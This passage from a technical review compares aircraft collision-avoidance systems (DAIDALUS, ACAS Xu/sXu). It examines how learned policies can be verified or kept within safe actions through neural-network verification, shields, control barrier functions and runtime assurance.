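|---|---|---|---|
| DAIDALUS, 4,000 ft | 9.71% | 0.0065% | 1.6% |
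| ACAS sXu, 2,000 ft | 20.7% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| DAIDALUS, 4,000 ft, priorities | 4.83% | 0.0041% | 0 |
| ACAS sXu, 2,000 ft, priorities | 10.9% | 20% | 0.0018% |
| DAIDALUS, 2,000 ft, priorities | 1.3% | 11% | 0 |

Without priorities, two aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other in about eight layouts with DAIDALUS and about 5,000 layouts with ACAS sXu. DAIDALUS's larger separation target explains much of the difference, but that target should also have caused longer detours, and DAIDALUS used less than half as much extra fuel as ACAS sXu. When both systems aimed for 2,000 ft and used priorities, DAIDALUS was still better on both measures. ACAS sXu lost separation less often than DAIDALUS (4.1% against 11%) only when ACAS sXu ran without priorities, and it then used about 16 times as much extra fuel.

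Romani de Oliveira and colleagues call the comparison "just notional", because each system has dozens of settings with no equivalent in the other. The runs in the table allowed only turns, although ACAS sXu can also order climbs and descents, and the comparison leaves out sensor errors, which ACAS X handles well. The researchers also had to write their own logic for returning to course, because neither standard covers it. They give no NMAC risk ratio, but ACAS sXu met the industry requirement for losses of well-clear separation, with 5.2% of the number that occurred without avoidance against a limit of 40%.

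Some aircraft were still flying after 1,000 seconds because each independently turned back towards its destination, met the same conflict and turned away again. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, found such cycles with ACAS Xu even with only two aircraft. A route planner they tested on the same eight encounters avoided both the cycles and any loss of well-clear separation. The planner knew where both aircraft were going and planned their routes together, so its success is better evidence for sharing flight plans than for either rules or optimisation.

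### Policies trained by deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network and needs no grid of states, but Katz and colleagues warn that the resulting policies are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe. Learned policies mostly did better than rules in the 2026 study of two drone fleets, but Ribeiro and colleagues' policy for complete manoeuvres did worse than a geometric law in dense traffic. That law is much simpler than DAIDALUS or TCAS, so the result does not show how the policy would compare with either.

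A network can also learn patterns specific to its simulator, so the choice of test traffic is especially important. Ribeiro and colleagues varied only the traffic density when they tested their policy for adjusting the geometric law. Wulfe's test on modelled real flights changed the flight paths, which is closer to what a policy would encounter in service.

### The 2016 ordering

The airliner results agree with the 2016 experiment, in which the directly optimised policy needed the fewest deviations at a given risk. The DAIDALUS results mostly favour the rule-based system. A rule-based system can evidently beat an optimised one when the traffic is dense, or when the optimised system was built for a different separation.

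The percentages also measure different things. Many TCAS and ACAS X alerts only instruct the pilot to carry on as before or not to climb, while a deviation in the 2016 experiment always means leaving the planned path. The 28% reduction in orders to climb or descend is therefore more comparable to the 2016 figures than the 59% reduction in all alerts.

Sunberg and colleagues' aircraft also obeyed at once, but remote pilots are slower. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) summarises trials with an early ACAS Xu in which pilots took 17 seconds on average to act on well-clear guidance, including the time to consult air traffic control. That delay would leave two seconds before the closest approach in the opening encounter. The pilots obeyed 94% of first orders to turn, but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. A system that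 keeps adjusting its advice, as the 2016 policy adjusts D, could lose some of its advantage if a person had to carry out each change.

None of these comparisons includes an optimised policy restricted to a trusted law, so none measures how much performance is lost through the restriction. One could measure this loss by restricting ACAS Xu to headings that DAIDALUS marks as safe and comparing it with the unrestricted version on encounters drawn from radar data. Both versions would have to protect the same separation, or the result would again mix the loss from the restriction with the loss from a larger safety margin.

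## Is a restricted policy easier to verify than an unrestricted one?

Sunberg and colleagues hope to make verification much easier by removing the need to examine the learned policy. They argue that if regulators have certified the trusted law for a range of D, a policy that only picks values from that range "should also be trusted and more easily certifiable". The law's certificate would then cover the policy even if it had been trained badly.

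This argument leaves out a premise. Certifying the law for each value of D establishes this:

- For every D in the range, the ownship is safe if it uses that D for the whole encounter.

A policy that resets D every second needs a stronger result:

- For every sequence of values in the range, the ownship is safe if it uses them one after another.

A proof about sequences of D values would also cover constant values, because a constant D is a sequence that never changes, but a proof about constant values wouldn't cover sequences in which D changes. Sunberg and colleagues assume that their law is trusted. They cite research towards verifying similar laws but prove nothing about their own.

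### Changing D in mid-encounter

Changing D is harmless if the ownship turns instantly and the intruder never turns, but real aircraft take time to turn. Suppose that in the opening encounter a policy alternates every second between a D of 152 m, which calls for a left turn of about 18 degrees, and a D of 305 m, which calls for a right turn of about 63 degrees. The ownship can turn only about 19 degrees in a second, so it repeatedly swings left and back, averaging about 9 degrees left of its course. Holding that average heading from the start would bring it within 126 m of the intruder, which is an NMAC.

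Recalculating every second helps, but the law's options get worse as the aircraft get closer. After eight seconds of alternating, a left turn must be at least about 80 degrees to give 152 m of separation, and the smallest right turn that does so has grown from 41 to 65 degrees. The ownship can still escape with a hard right turn. If the policy had kept D at either value from the start, the first turn would have resolved the conflict.

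A well-trained policy might never alternate like this, but a certificate for fixed values of D doesn't rule it out. Optimised systems have behaved similarly. An early version of ACAS X reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds.

### When the intruder turns

The certificate also depends on assumptions about the intruder. In the encounter where straight flight gives a predicted miss of 200 m, a D of 152 m keeps the ownship on course. If the intruder then turns 10 degrees towards the ownship, its velocity changes from (−60, 0) to (−59.1, −10.4) metres per second. Its velocity relative to the ownship becomes (−89.1, −10.4), and the predicted miss falls to about 82 m, inside the NMAC radius of 152 m.

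This early in the encounter, the law can correct the problem. One second later, a right turn of about 13 degrees would bring the predicted miss back up to 152 m. The law tests headings 10 degrees apart in this example, so it would command a 20-degree turn, which gives about 188 m. But suppose the intruder flies straight until five seconds before the aircraft would pass, then abruptly turns 30 degrees towards the ownship. Even if the ownship immediately banks right as hard as it can, the aircraft pass about 147 m apart. The smallest D is therefore safe only while the intruder flies straight.

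Such an abrupt turn is rare even in the 2016 encounter model, where it is three standard deviations from the average, but smaller turns add up. At the setting Sunberg and colleagues used for their comparison, about 5% of the dangerous encounters still ended in an NMAC, although the policy never chose a D outside its permitted range.

### Repairing the argument

One fix is to raise the smallest D until it covers the intruder's turns. After a 10-degree turn, an intruder flying at 60 metres per second moves about 10 m sideways every second, or 115 m in the 11 seconds before the aircraft pass. The smallest D would have to be about 270 m, which rules out two of the policy's five values. Covering a 30-degree turn would take about 480 m and leave only the largest value, which in this encounter means a right-angle turn. A minimum that shrank as the aircraft got closer would waste less space but make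 the law harder to certify.

Another repair is to prove that any sequence of permitted choices is safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) show how in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, using one car following another as their main example. They start with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. The following car may always brake fully, and may choose another acceleration if the gap and the closing speed meet a stated condition.

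In a made-up example, a car is closing a 25 m gap at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and makes a decision every second. Holding its speed is permitted because it uses 10 m of the gap in the next second and then needs another 10 m to brake. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is not permitted because it uses 11 m and then needs 14.4 m to brake, which is 0.4 m too much. Whichever permitted action the controller chooses, full braking will still work a second later.

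The proof about the envelope allows the controller to make any permitted choice at each step, for any number of steps, so it covers every way of switching. A separate tool checks that the neural network always chooses a permitted action. Although the tool checks only one decision at a time, a successful check and the proof together guarantee safety for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues proved that a vertical collision-avoidance network was safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and mapped all the regions of counterexamples in others.

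The same approach could work for the 2016 law. The envelope would contain every heading from which the ownship, one second later, could still turn far enough to stay at least 152 m from the intruder, however the intruder turned within a stated limit. The policy could then use any D that produced such a heading. Engineers could prove this property in advance or have the aircraft check it in flight before accepting each D. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues use a related condition for an aircraft that switches between a classical controller and a neural network. The network flies as long as possible, provided the aircraft can always recover within a fixed time.

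The proofs by Cleaveland and colleagues cover successive advisories against a manoeuvring intruder, but only for climbs and descents, so the Sunberg law would need its own proof for turns.

### Checking a network one answer at a time

The alternative is to verify the unrestricted policy itself. Much of the research on this uses the same example, a set of neural networks that compress an early version of the ACAS Xu table. As Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the table for turns takes more than 2 GB even after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. The networks are about a thousand times smaller than the table.

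There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. These pass through six layers of 50 units. Each unit outputs a learned weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The network then outputs a score for each of five advisories: carry on, turn weakly left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or turn strongly left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

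For any given combination of units that output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, so a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

The researchers who first verified these networks wrote ten properties that the networks should have. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network should output a command to turn. Checking the ten properties on the relevant networks gives 186 problems. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes these problems and gives each tool 116 seconds per problem.

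All these checks apply to single outputs. A network that alternated every second between strong left and strong right turns would satisfy the property about turning each time, while the ownship flew almost straight at the intruder. Much recent work has the same limit. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) estimates how likely a network is to output "clear of conflict" where one of the ten properties forbids it.

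### Following whole flights forwards

To prove that no encounter ends in an NMAC, a verifier has to include the motion of both aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They built two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, VerticalCAS for climbs and descents and HorizontalCAS for turns. They then trained networks to imitate the systems' tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables 94.9% of the time for VerticalCAS and 97.9% for HorizontalCAS.

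The method divides the possible states into small cells and uses a verification tool to find every advisory the network could issue in each cell. It then calculates every cell the aircraft might reach one second later, allowing any of those advisories from any state in the cell. This step repeats until the set of reachable cells stops changing or includes a near mid-air collision (NMAC). If the set stops changing without including an NMAC, the system is safe for unlimited time under the model's assumptions. If it includes an NMAC, the system may still be safe, because the method counts some paths that no aircraft could fly.

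For HorizontalCAS, this took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries to the verification tool and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart, but only for an ownship at 200 ft/s that turns at exactly the advised rate and an intruder at 185 ft/s that never turns. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary even slightly. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more readily, they could prove safety for turn rates within 0.2 degrees per second of the expected value, but the networks gave more alerts. By comparison, the intruder in the 2016 simulations typically turns at 10 degrees per second.

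They couldn't prove safety when the two aircraft had the same speed. This was partly because the method includes impossible paths, but an intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the ownship could also chase it into an NMAC. The 2016 intruder flies twice as fast as its ownship, so no policy, restricted or not, could be proved safe if that intruder could turn freely.

VerticalCAS was easier to verify, taking 5.54 CPU-hours for the network questions. With a level intruder, it remained safe when the pilot's acceleration was within 5 ft/s² of the expected value, but the proof failed at 6 ft/s².

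A three-second pilot delay also made NMACs reachable, because the network kept switching its orders. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the network orders a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier order to climb, so the ownship passes above the intruder, and the network now orders a climb. Each order makes sense when the network issues it, but the pilot is always following an out-of-date one. Julian and Kochenderfer then restricted the switching with a rule that prevents a second reversal, which made it possible to verify the delayed system.

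They suggest the same remedy for sensor errors in HorizontalCAS. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, questions about the network took about a hundred times as long to answer, and the proof still failed. In many cells the network could order either a strong left turn or a strong right turn, so it might keep switching between them until the aircraft collided.

### Working backwards from a collision

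Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 original networks over their full range of speeds. To keep the number of cases finite, they round the state before the network sees it. At their coarsest setting, positions are rounded to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. The network then gives one answer for each rounded state, and a computer can find that answer just by running the network. Their method works backwards:

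1. Divide all NMAC states into small pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory.
3. Run the network on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep the states in which it would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin.

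If no piece leads back to a starting state, the rounded system is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding. When the replay ends safely, they make the rounding finer and try again. The process ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample.

The search's assumptions favour the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Even so, the search usually found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in the original system in less than a minute.

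In the most worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s approaches from behind an ownship flying at 114 ft/s. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and if it flew straight, the two would pass about 4,300 ft apart. Instead, the network starts a right turn when the intruder is about 54,500 ft away and keeps turning for nearly a minute. This brings the ownship back across the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 ft of each other.

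In another case, the cause appears to be how the network represents direction. Bearings of −180 and +180 degrees both place the intruder directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. When the intruder's bearing crosses from one to the other a few seconds before the NMAC, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving networks the sine and cosine of each angle, which removes the jump in the input.

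The counterexamples are rare. In Bak and Tran's random simulations, about 17 in every 1.5 million runs ended in an NMAC when the aircraft were at the same height, and about one in 21 million did when they started at different heights and were converging. The simulations also missed some of the speeds at which the backward search found NMACs. The backward search found one with the ownship flying at 964 ft/s, while the fastest ownship in a comparable simulated NMAC was flying at 343 ft/s. In the 964 ft/s case, however, the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when they lost vertical separation, just inside the 500 ft limit.

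The counterexamples show that the ten properties establish little about a whole flight. Because these networks imitate an early prototype, the results don't show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s when they limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and the proof failed at speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. The proof also checks for NMACs only once a second. It covers only the rounded system, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs in flight for the proof to apply.

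### Keeping part of the table

Another approach is to prove that the network gives the same advice as the table, and to keep the table wherever the proof fails. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues designed such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divide the states into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box, verification tools try to prove that the network can give only advice that the table also gives there. If the proof fails, the system stores that part of the table. In flight, the system uses the table if the current state falls in a stored box, and the network otherwise.

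They tested the design with both aircraft at the same height and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 ft/s, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast, approximate tool settled the easy ones in about 15 minutes, but slower, exact tools needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest, depending on the network. Allowing the speeds to vary would produce about 36.8 billion boxes and take centuries at the same rate.

Christensen and colleagues avoid most of this work by checking only the grid points of the table. They run the network at every point and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. Even a poor network produces a correct system, but it needs a larger table of corrections. Their networks were right at 99.65% of the points for HorizontalCAS, after 77 hours of training, and 97.77% for VerticalCAS, after 269 hours. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point, much as in Bak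 and Tran's method, so the guarantee doesn't cover the advice the original table would give between points.

The complete systems take up 4.76 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 222.83 MiB for VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, but their tables are far smaller than the ACAS X tables. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would need only about 2 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36 MB for VerticalCAS. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, but the HorizontalCAS networks alone would still be larger than the plain list. The approach might save more memory at full scale, where each part of the ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, if a network could be as accurate there.

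Both hybrids rely on the argument that a combined system that always gives the table's advice is exactly as safe as the table. Such a system avoids the problem of switching because it copies the table's whole sequence of advice. But it also copies the table's mistakes, and Jeannin and colleagues found many states in which an ACAS X table gave advice that failed their safety tests.

### Where a restriction would save work

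The methods prove different things, so their computing costs are only roughly comparable:

| Method | What it proves | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards through cells (HorizontalCAS) | No NMAC at one pair of speeds | 227 CPU-hours |
| Backwards from NMACs (rounded ACAS Xu networks) | No NMAC at the same pair of speeds | 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| Backwards from NMACs, fast ownship | No NMAC at any intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s | 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors |
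| Hybrid, checked in boxes | Advice matches the table at one pair of speeds | 48 to 63 hours |
| Hybrid, checked at grid points | Advice matches the table at every grid point | 77 and 269 hours, including training |

The backward method's 61 seconds amount to about two CPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of the CPU time the forward method needed at the same speeds, even though the backward method's networks were larger.

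A restricted policy could also reduce the computation the forward method needs. Most of the 227 CPU-hours were used to determine which advisories the network might issue in each cell. With the trusted law, a verifier could skip that step and assume the policy might choose any of the five values of D. A short formula gives the resulting headings. The proof would then hold for every policy that sets D, so engineers could retrain the policy without repeating it. An unrestricted network needs a new proof whenever its weights change.

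The drawback is that the verifier would have to allow for every possible sequence of D, including the alternating one in the opening encounter, so the proof might fail because of sequences that the trained policy would never choose. Engineers could then limit how often D may change, as Julian and Kochenderfer limited reversals, or verify the trained policy itself. The backward method looks suited to verifying the 2016 system's policy, because it only needs to run the policy and both aircraft fly at fixed speeds.

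Any such proof would also need a limit on how sharply the intruder can turn. The 2016 encounter model has no such limit because its turn rates follow a normal distribution. The HorizontalCAS results suggest that a workable limit could be far below 10 degrees per second. A probabilistic guarantee, the subject of *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), could allow for rare sharp turns, but it would be only as reliable as the encounter model that supplied the probabilities.

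## What other methods keep a learned policy within safe actions?

Sunberg and colleagues' policy only sets D. Most other methods let the learned policy command the aircraft directly and intervene only when a command is unsafe. They differ in when they intervene and what the aircraft does instead.

### One turn, five methods

Suppose an intruder is 600 m ahead, flying straight at the ownship at 60 m per second, while the ownship flies at 30 m per second. The policy can choose one of five turn rates for the next second: 8 or 19 degrees per second to either side, or zero. Engineers have approved one escape manoeuvre, a hard right turn through 90 degrees followed by straight flight. A turn rate counts as safe if starting the escape after one second at that rate would still keep the two aircraft at least 152 m apart.

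| Turn rate for the next second | Miss distance if the escape follows | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 19° left | 92 m | no |
| 8° left | 121 m | no |
| straight on | 140 m | no |
| 8° right | 158 m | yes |
| 19° right | 180 m | yes |

The policy would like to fly straight on. Each method deals with this differently:

| Method | What happens | Turn in the next second |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy may choose only from the two safe rates | 8° right, if it prefers the gentler turn |
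| Replacement | The policy proposes flying straight, and a fixed rule substitutes a safe action | 19° right, if that is the substitute |
| Projection | A filter moves the proposal to the nearest safe turn rate | just over 5° right |
| Switching | A backup controller takes over and flies the escape | 19° right, and more to follow |
| Adjusting D | The policy sets D, and the trusted law picks the heading | 19° to one side, whatever the D |

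The last row looks odd because even the smallest D requires a turn of about 45 degrees here, and the aircraft can turn only 19 degrees in a second. The trusted law would also have ordered a turn when the intruder was 1,500 m away. The other four methods would have let the ownship fly straight until the intruder was about 630 m away, almost ten seconds later. Checking the escape manoeuvre therefore lets the aircraft wait before turning without giving up the guarantee. This kind of waiting probably helped the directly optimised policy in the 2016 simulations.

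Like the trusted law's predictions, this guarantee assumes that the intruder flies straight. Engineers can include intruder turns in the check, but it then permits fewer actions and intervenes sooner.

The check also rejects some harmless actions. An aircraft that turned 8 degrees left and then hard left would pass the intruder at 158 m, the same distance as with the mirror-image manoeuvre to the right. The check rejects the left turn only because the approved escape goes right.

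### Shields as lists of permitted actions

A shield assigns a set of permitted actions to every state. In the example, the set contains the two right turns. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield masks forbidden actions so that the policy chooses only from the permitted set, while a post-shield replaces a forbidden action after the policy has chosen it. Either kind can be converted into the other, so masking and replacement can enforce the same limits. With masking, though, the policy itself chooses which safe action the aircraft flies.

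*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses masking for a simulated hypersonic vehicle that a policy steers by angle of attack and throttle. The method computes the permitted actions before learning starts. It first removes every action that would break a hard limit in the next step, then every action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left. These removals may leave other states without permitted actions, so the method repeats the process until nothing changes. The result is a control invariant set, but only for a finite-state model of the vehicle.

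A worst-case shield permits an action only if no possible outcome makes an accident unavoidable. Heck and colleagues explain that no policy can cause an accident under such a shield, and that the shield never interferes with a policy that was already completely safe. But it also forbids actions with a one-in-a-billion risk. In the 2016 encounter model, the intruder's random turns have no upper limit, so almost any action near an intruder carries some tiny risk, and a worst-case shield would forbid it.

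A probabilistic shield allows a stated amount of risk, but risk builds up during a flight. Ten decisions that each add one percentage point bring the total to about 10%, even if each is acceptable on its own. Heck and colleagues show that a widely used type of probabilistic shield, which evaluates each action separately, doesn't guarantee any limit on the total risk.

They also prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. In an encounter version of their proof, the intruder turns left or right with equal probability. After either turn, the ownship can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause an NMAC, and the accepted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action only after a left turn stays within this limit, as does one that takes it only after a right turn. A shield that allows both policies has to permit the bad action after either turn, so a third policy could take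 it both times and cause an NMAC in every encounter. To keep the risk within the limit, the shield must interfere with at least one acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues build the shield around what a particular policy tends to do. They start with a worst-case shield and go through a record of the policy's decisions. They permit another of these decisions only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the risk limit.

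One test of the new shield used a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid obstacles and other drones. A greedy policy, which ignored safety, had a 24% chance of an accident. With an accepted risk of 20%, the worst-case shield allowed 21% of this policy's choices and the new shield allowed 66%. With an accepted risk of 1%, the new shield allowed only 22%. A more cautious policy had a 1.4% chance of an accident without a shield, and accepting a 1% risk raised the share of its choices that were allowed from 55% to 83%. At the low risks that aviation accepts, these shields therefore seem useful mainly for policies that are already nearly safe enough.

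Heck and colleagues also show that changing a shield in the middle of an episode may let an unsafe policy through, even if every version of the shield is safe. They avoid this by updating the shield only between episodes. Similarly, a certificate for each fixed D does not guarantee safety when the policy keeps changing D.

Their shields require the exact probability of every outcome. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate these probabilities while the policy learns. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and permits it.

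In the standard version of the shield, an action must give at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest. The length of this look-ahead can greatly affect safety. In one test, the policy chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk of an accident at each of 100 steps. With a 75-step look-ahead, the shield let the policy take the risky road and 40.1% of episodes ended in an accident, compared with none with a 100-step look-ahead.

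Brorholt and colleagues also tested a simple aircraft-avoidance task in which the other aircraft changes height at random. The finished policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%. The shield mostly had to use its fallback rule in this task, and it does not account for risk taken earlier in the episode.

### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

Projection suits commands that can take any value within a range, such as a bank angle or a turn rate. It often relies on a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the state x that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. A command u is acceptable if

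ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. The filter picks the acceptable command that is closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x).

In the example, let the margin h be the number of metres by which the escape would clear the 152 m limit if the ownship started it now, which is 180 − 152 = 28 m. Flying straight uses up this margin at 40 m per second, while a hard right turn uses up none, because it is the start of the escape. Gentler right turns use it up at rates in between. With γ at 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 28 m per second, so the ownship must turn right at about 6 degrees per second. (The figure in the table was just over 5 because it was based on the margin after a full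 second.) With γ at 0.5, the minimum is about 12 degrees per second, and with γ at 2 the ownship may still fly straight. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The present distance minus 152 m would fail here because turning doesn't change the closing speed at once. The aircraft close at 90 metres per second, so with γ at 1, straight flight would satisfy the condition until they were 242 m apart, but the escape has to start by about 540 m. By the time the condition fails, no turn can satisfy it.

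*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to limit a simulated unmanned aircraft's rotation rates and keep its bank and pitch angles within 30 degrees. The angle limits require a version of the condition that depends on how quickly h's rate of change is changing, because an aileron changes the roll rate first and the bank angle only afterwards.

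A filter also needs extra margin for errors in its model of the aircraft. Raguse and colleagues estimate the combined effect of those errors during flight, so the margin only has to cover errors in the estimate. In their simulated flight, a conventional controller without the filter exceeded the bank limit. With the learned component and the filter, the aircraft stayed within its limits, even though the guidance system twice commanded angles beyond them. They show only one simulated flight, with limits on the aircraft's attitude and no object trying to hit it.

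### Backup manoeuvres, and a test on a fighter jet

The h in the turning example came from predicting what would happen if the ownship began its escape immediately. This is the backup-set method, and Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, state it as a formula. The designer supplies a backup manoeuvre and a small set of states in which the aircraft can safely stay by continuing that manoeuvre. The margin in state x is then

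h_I(x) = min { h_b(state after T seconds), smallest h at any time from 0 to T },

where the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre for T seconds from x. The function h measures the distance from the nearest limit, and h_b measures how far inside the small set the aircraft ends up. If h_I is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre breaks no limit on the way and ends in a place where the aircraft can stay safe. All such states together form a control invariant set, usually much larger than the small one the designer began with. The aircraft never has to store this set, because it can recalculate the prediction as it flies.

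Projection would also need to know how h_I changes with each coordinate of the state, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft. Singletary and colleagues avoid this in their system, Guardrails, by mixing two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

The pilot may be a person or a learned policy. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the limit, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup command. In the turning example, with β set to 0.05 per metre, λ is about 0.25 at a margin of 28 m. If the policy commands straight flight there, the aircraft turns right at nearly 5 degrees per second. At a margin of 14 m, it turns at half the full turn rate.

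A mixture of two commands can be worse than either. If the policy commanded a hard left turn at a margin of 14 m, averaging it with a hard right turn would send the aircraft straight ahead. Safety depends on λ rising to 1 as the margin runs out, so the system has to update the mixture continually.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They completed 14 test scenarios in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

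In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly past the limits of 18,700 and 22,700 ft in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. In a geofence test, the pilot flew straight at an invisible wall, and Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying alongside the wall. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot kept trying to roll towards the wall, and the system cancelled nearly all of the command. In another test, the pilot turned steeply towards the wall while approaching the altitude floor, then pulled up hard. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but limited the command to 4 g.

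The aircraft overshot the g limits by fractions of a g. For these limits, the system only capped the command, on the assumption that the aircraft would settle smoothly at the commanded value. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the jet bobbed gently as λ rose and fell. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Guardrails also began to act farther above the altitude floor than it had to.

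These flights show that a backup-set filter can run on a real aircraft flown by a pilot determined to defeat it. They did not test collision avoidance, which Singletary and colleagues leave for future work. Walls and altitude limits don't move, so the filter's predictions needed only a model of the ownship, and the simple model used in the tests treated the jet as a point and ignored wind. With an intruder, the system would also have to predict what another pilot would do. The tests didn't involve a learned policy either, although the filter handles a command the same way whatever its source.

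### Learning when to switch

Runtime assurance (RTA) monitors an unverified controller in flight and intervenes when safety is threatened. Its simplest form switches between the unverified controller and a backup, and the switching rule largely determines how conservative the system is.

A monitor can simulate the unverified controller for a few seconds and switch to a backup if the controller would break a limit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) points out that this rule, like other fixed look-aheads, can switch too late, because the flight can look safe until the backup can no longer save it. Checking whether the backup can still keep the aircraft safe avoids this problem but may switch too early, because the unverified controller may have its own way out, like the left turn that the approved escape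 ruled out.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to decide when to switch to a backup. They simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace, in random winds strong enough to push it out on about a quarter of flights. The backup was to cut the motors and release a parachute, which can't be undone. As a baseline, they released the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge, whether it was flying along the edge or heading straight for it.

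The learned rule also uses the drone's velocity and the wind. The penalty is 1 point for leaving the box and α points for releasing the parachute, so releasing it is worthwhile roughly when the chance of leaving exceeds α. Lazarus and colleagues limited the rule to a weighted sum of nine features so that people could read and check it. When they plotted the share of flights that stayed in the box against the share that used the parachute, the learned rule's curve was better than the baseline's throughout, though they don't give the figures in a table.

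Training was difficult because learning normally involves trying random actions, which could release the parachute unnecessarily. If the learner picks at random on 1% of steps, and half of those picks release the parachute, a 500-step flight has a 92% chance of ending this way, so the learner would rarely experience a completed flight. Lazarus and colleagues avoided this by starting from flights controlled by the baseline rule.

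Miller and colleagues used a backup that can hand control back. Their tasks have one vehicle following another closely without hitting it, and the learned switch earns a point for every step on which the unverified controller is in charge. An unsafe state carries a penalty of

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of steps and γ is now the factor by which each step's delay shrinks a reward. With γ at 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points, while the total reward for using the unverified controller can never exceed 200. Even at the very end of a run, an accident wipes out everything a policy could gain. They prove that the best policy under this reward is therefore safe whenever a safe policy exists.

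They compared the learned switch with a look-ahead rule that calculates every state the vehicle could reach. The table shows how much of the time each rule left the unverified controller in charge, averaged over 100 random runs:

| Task | Learned switch | Look-ahead rule |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a vehicle that turns | 56.6% | 7.4% |
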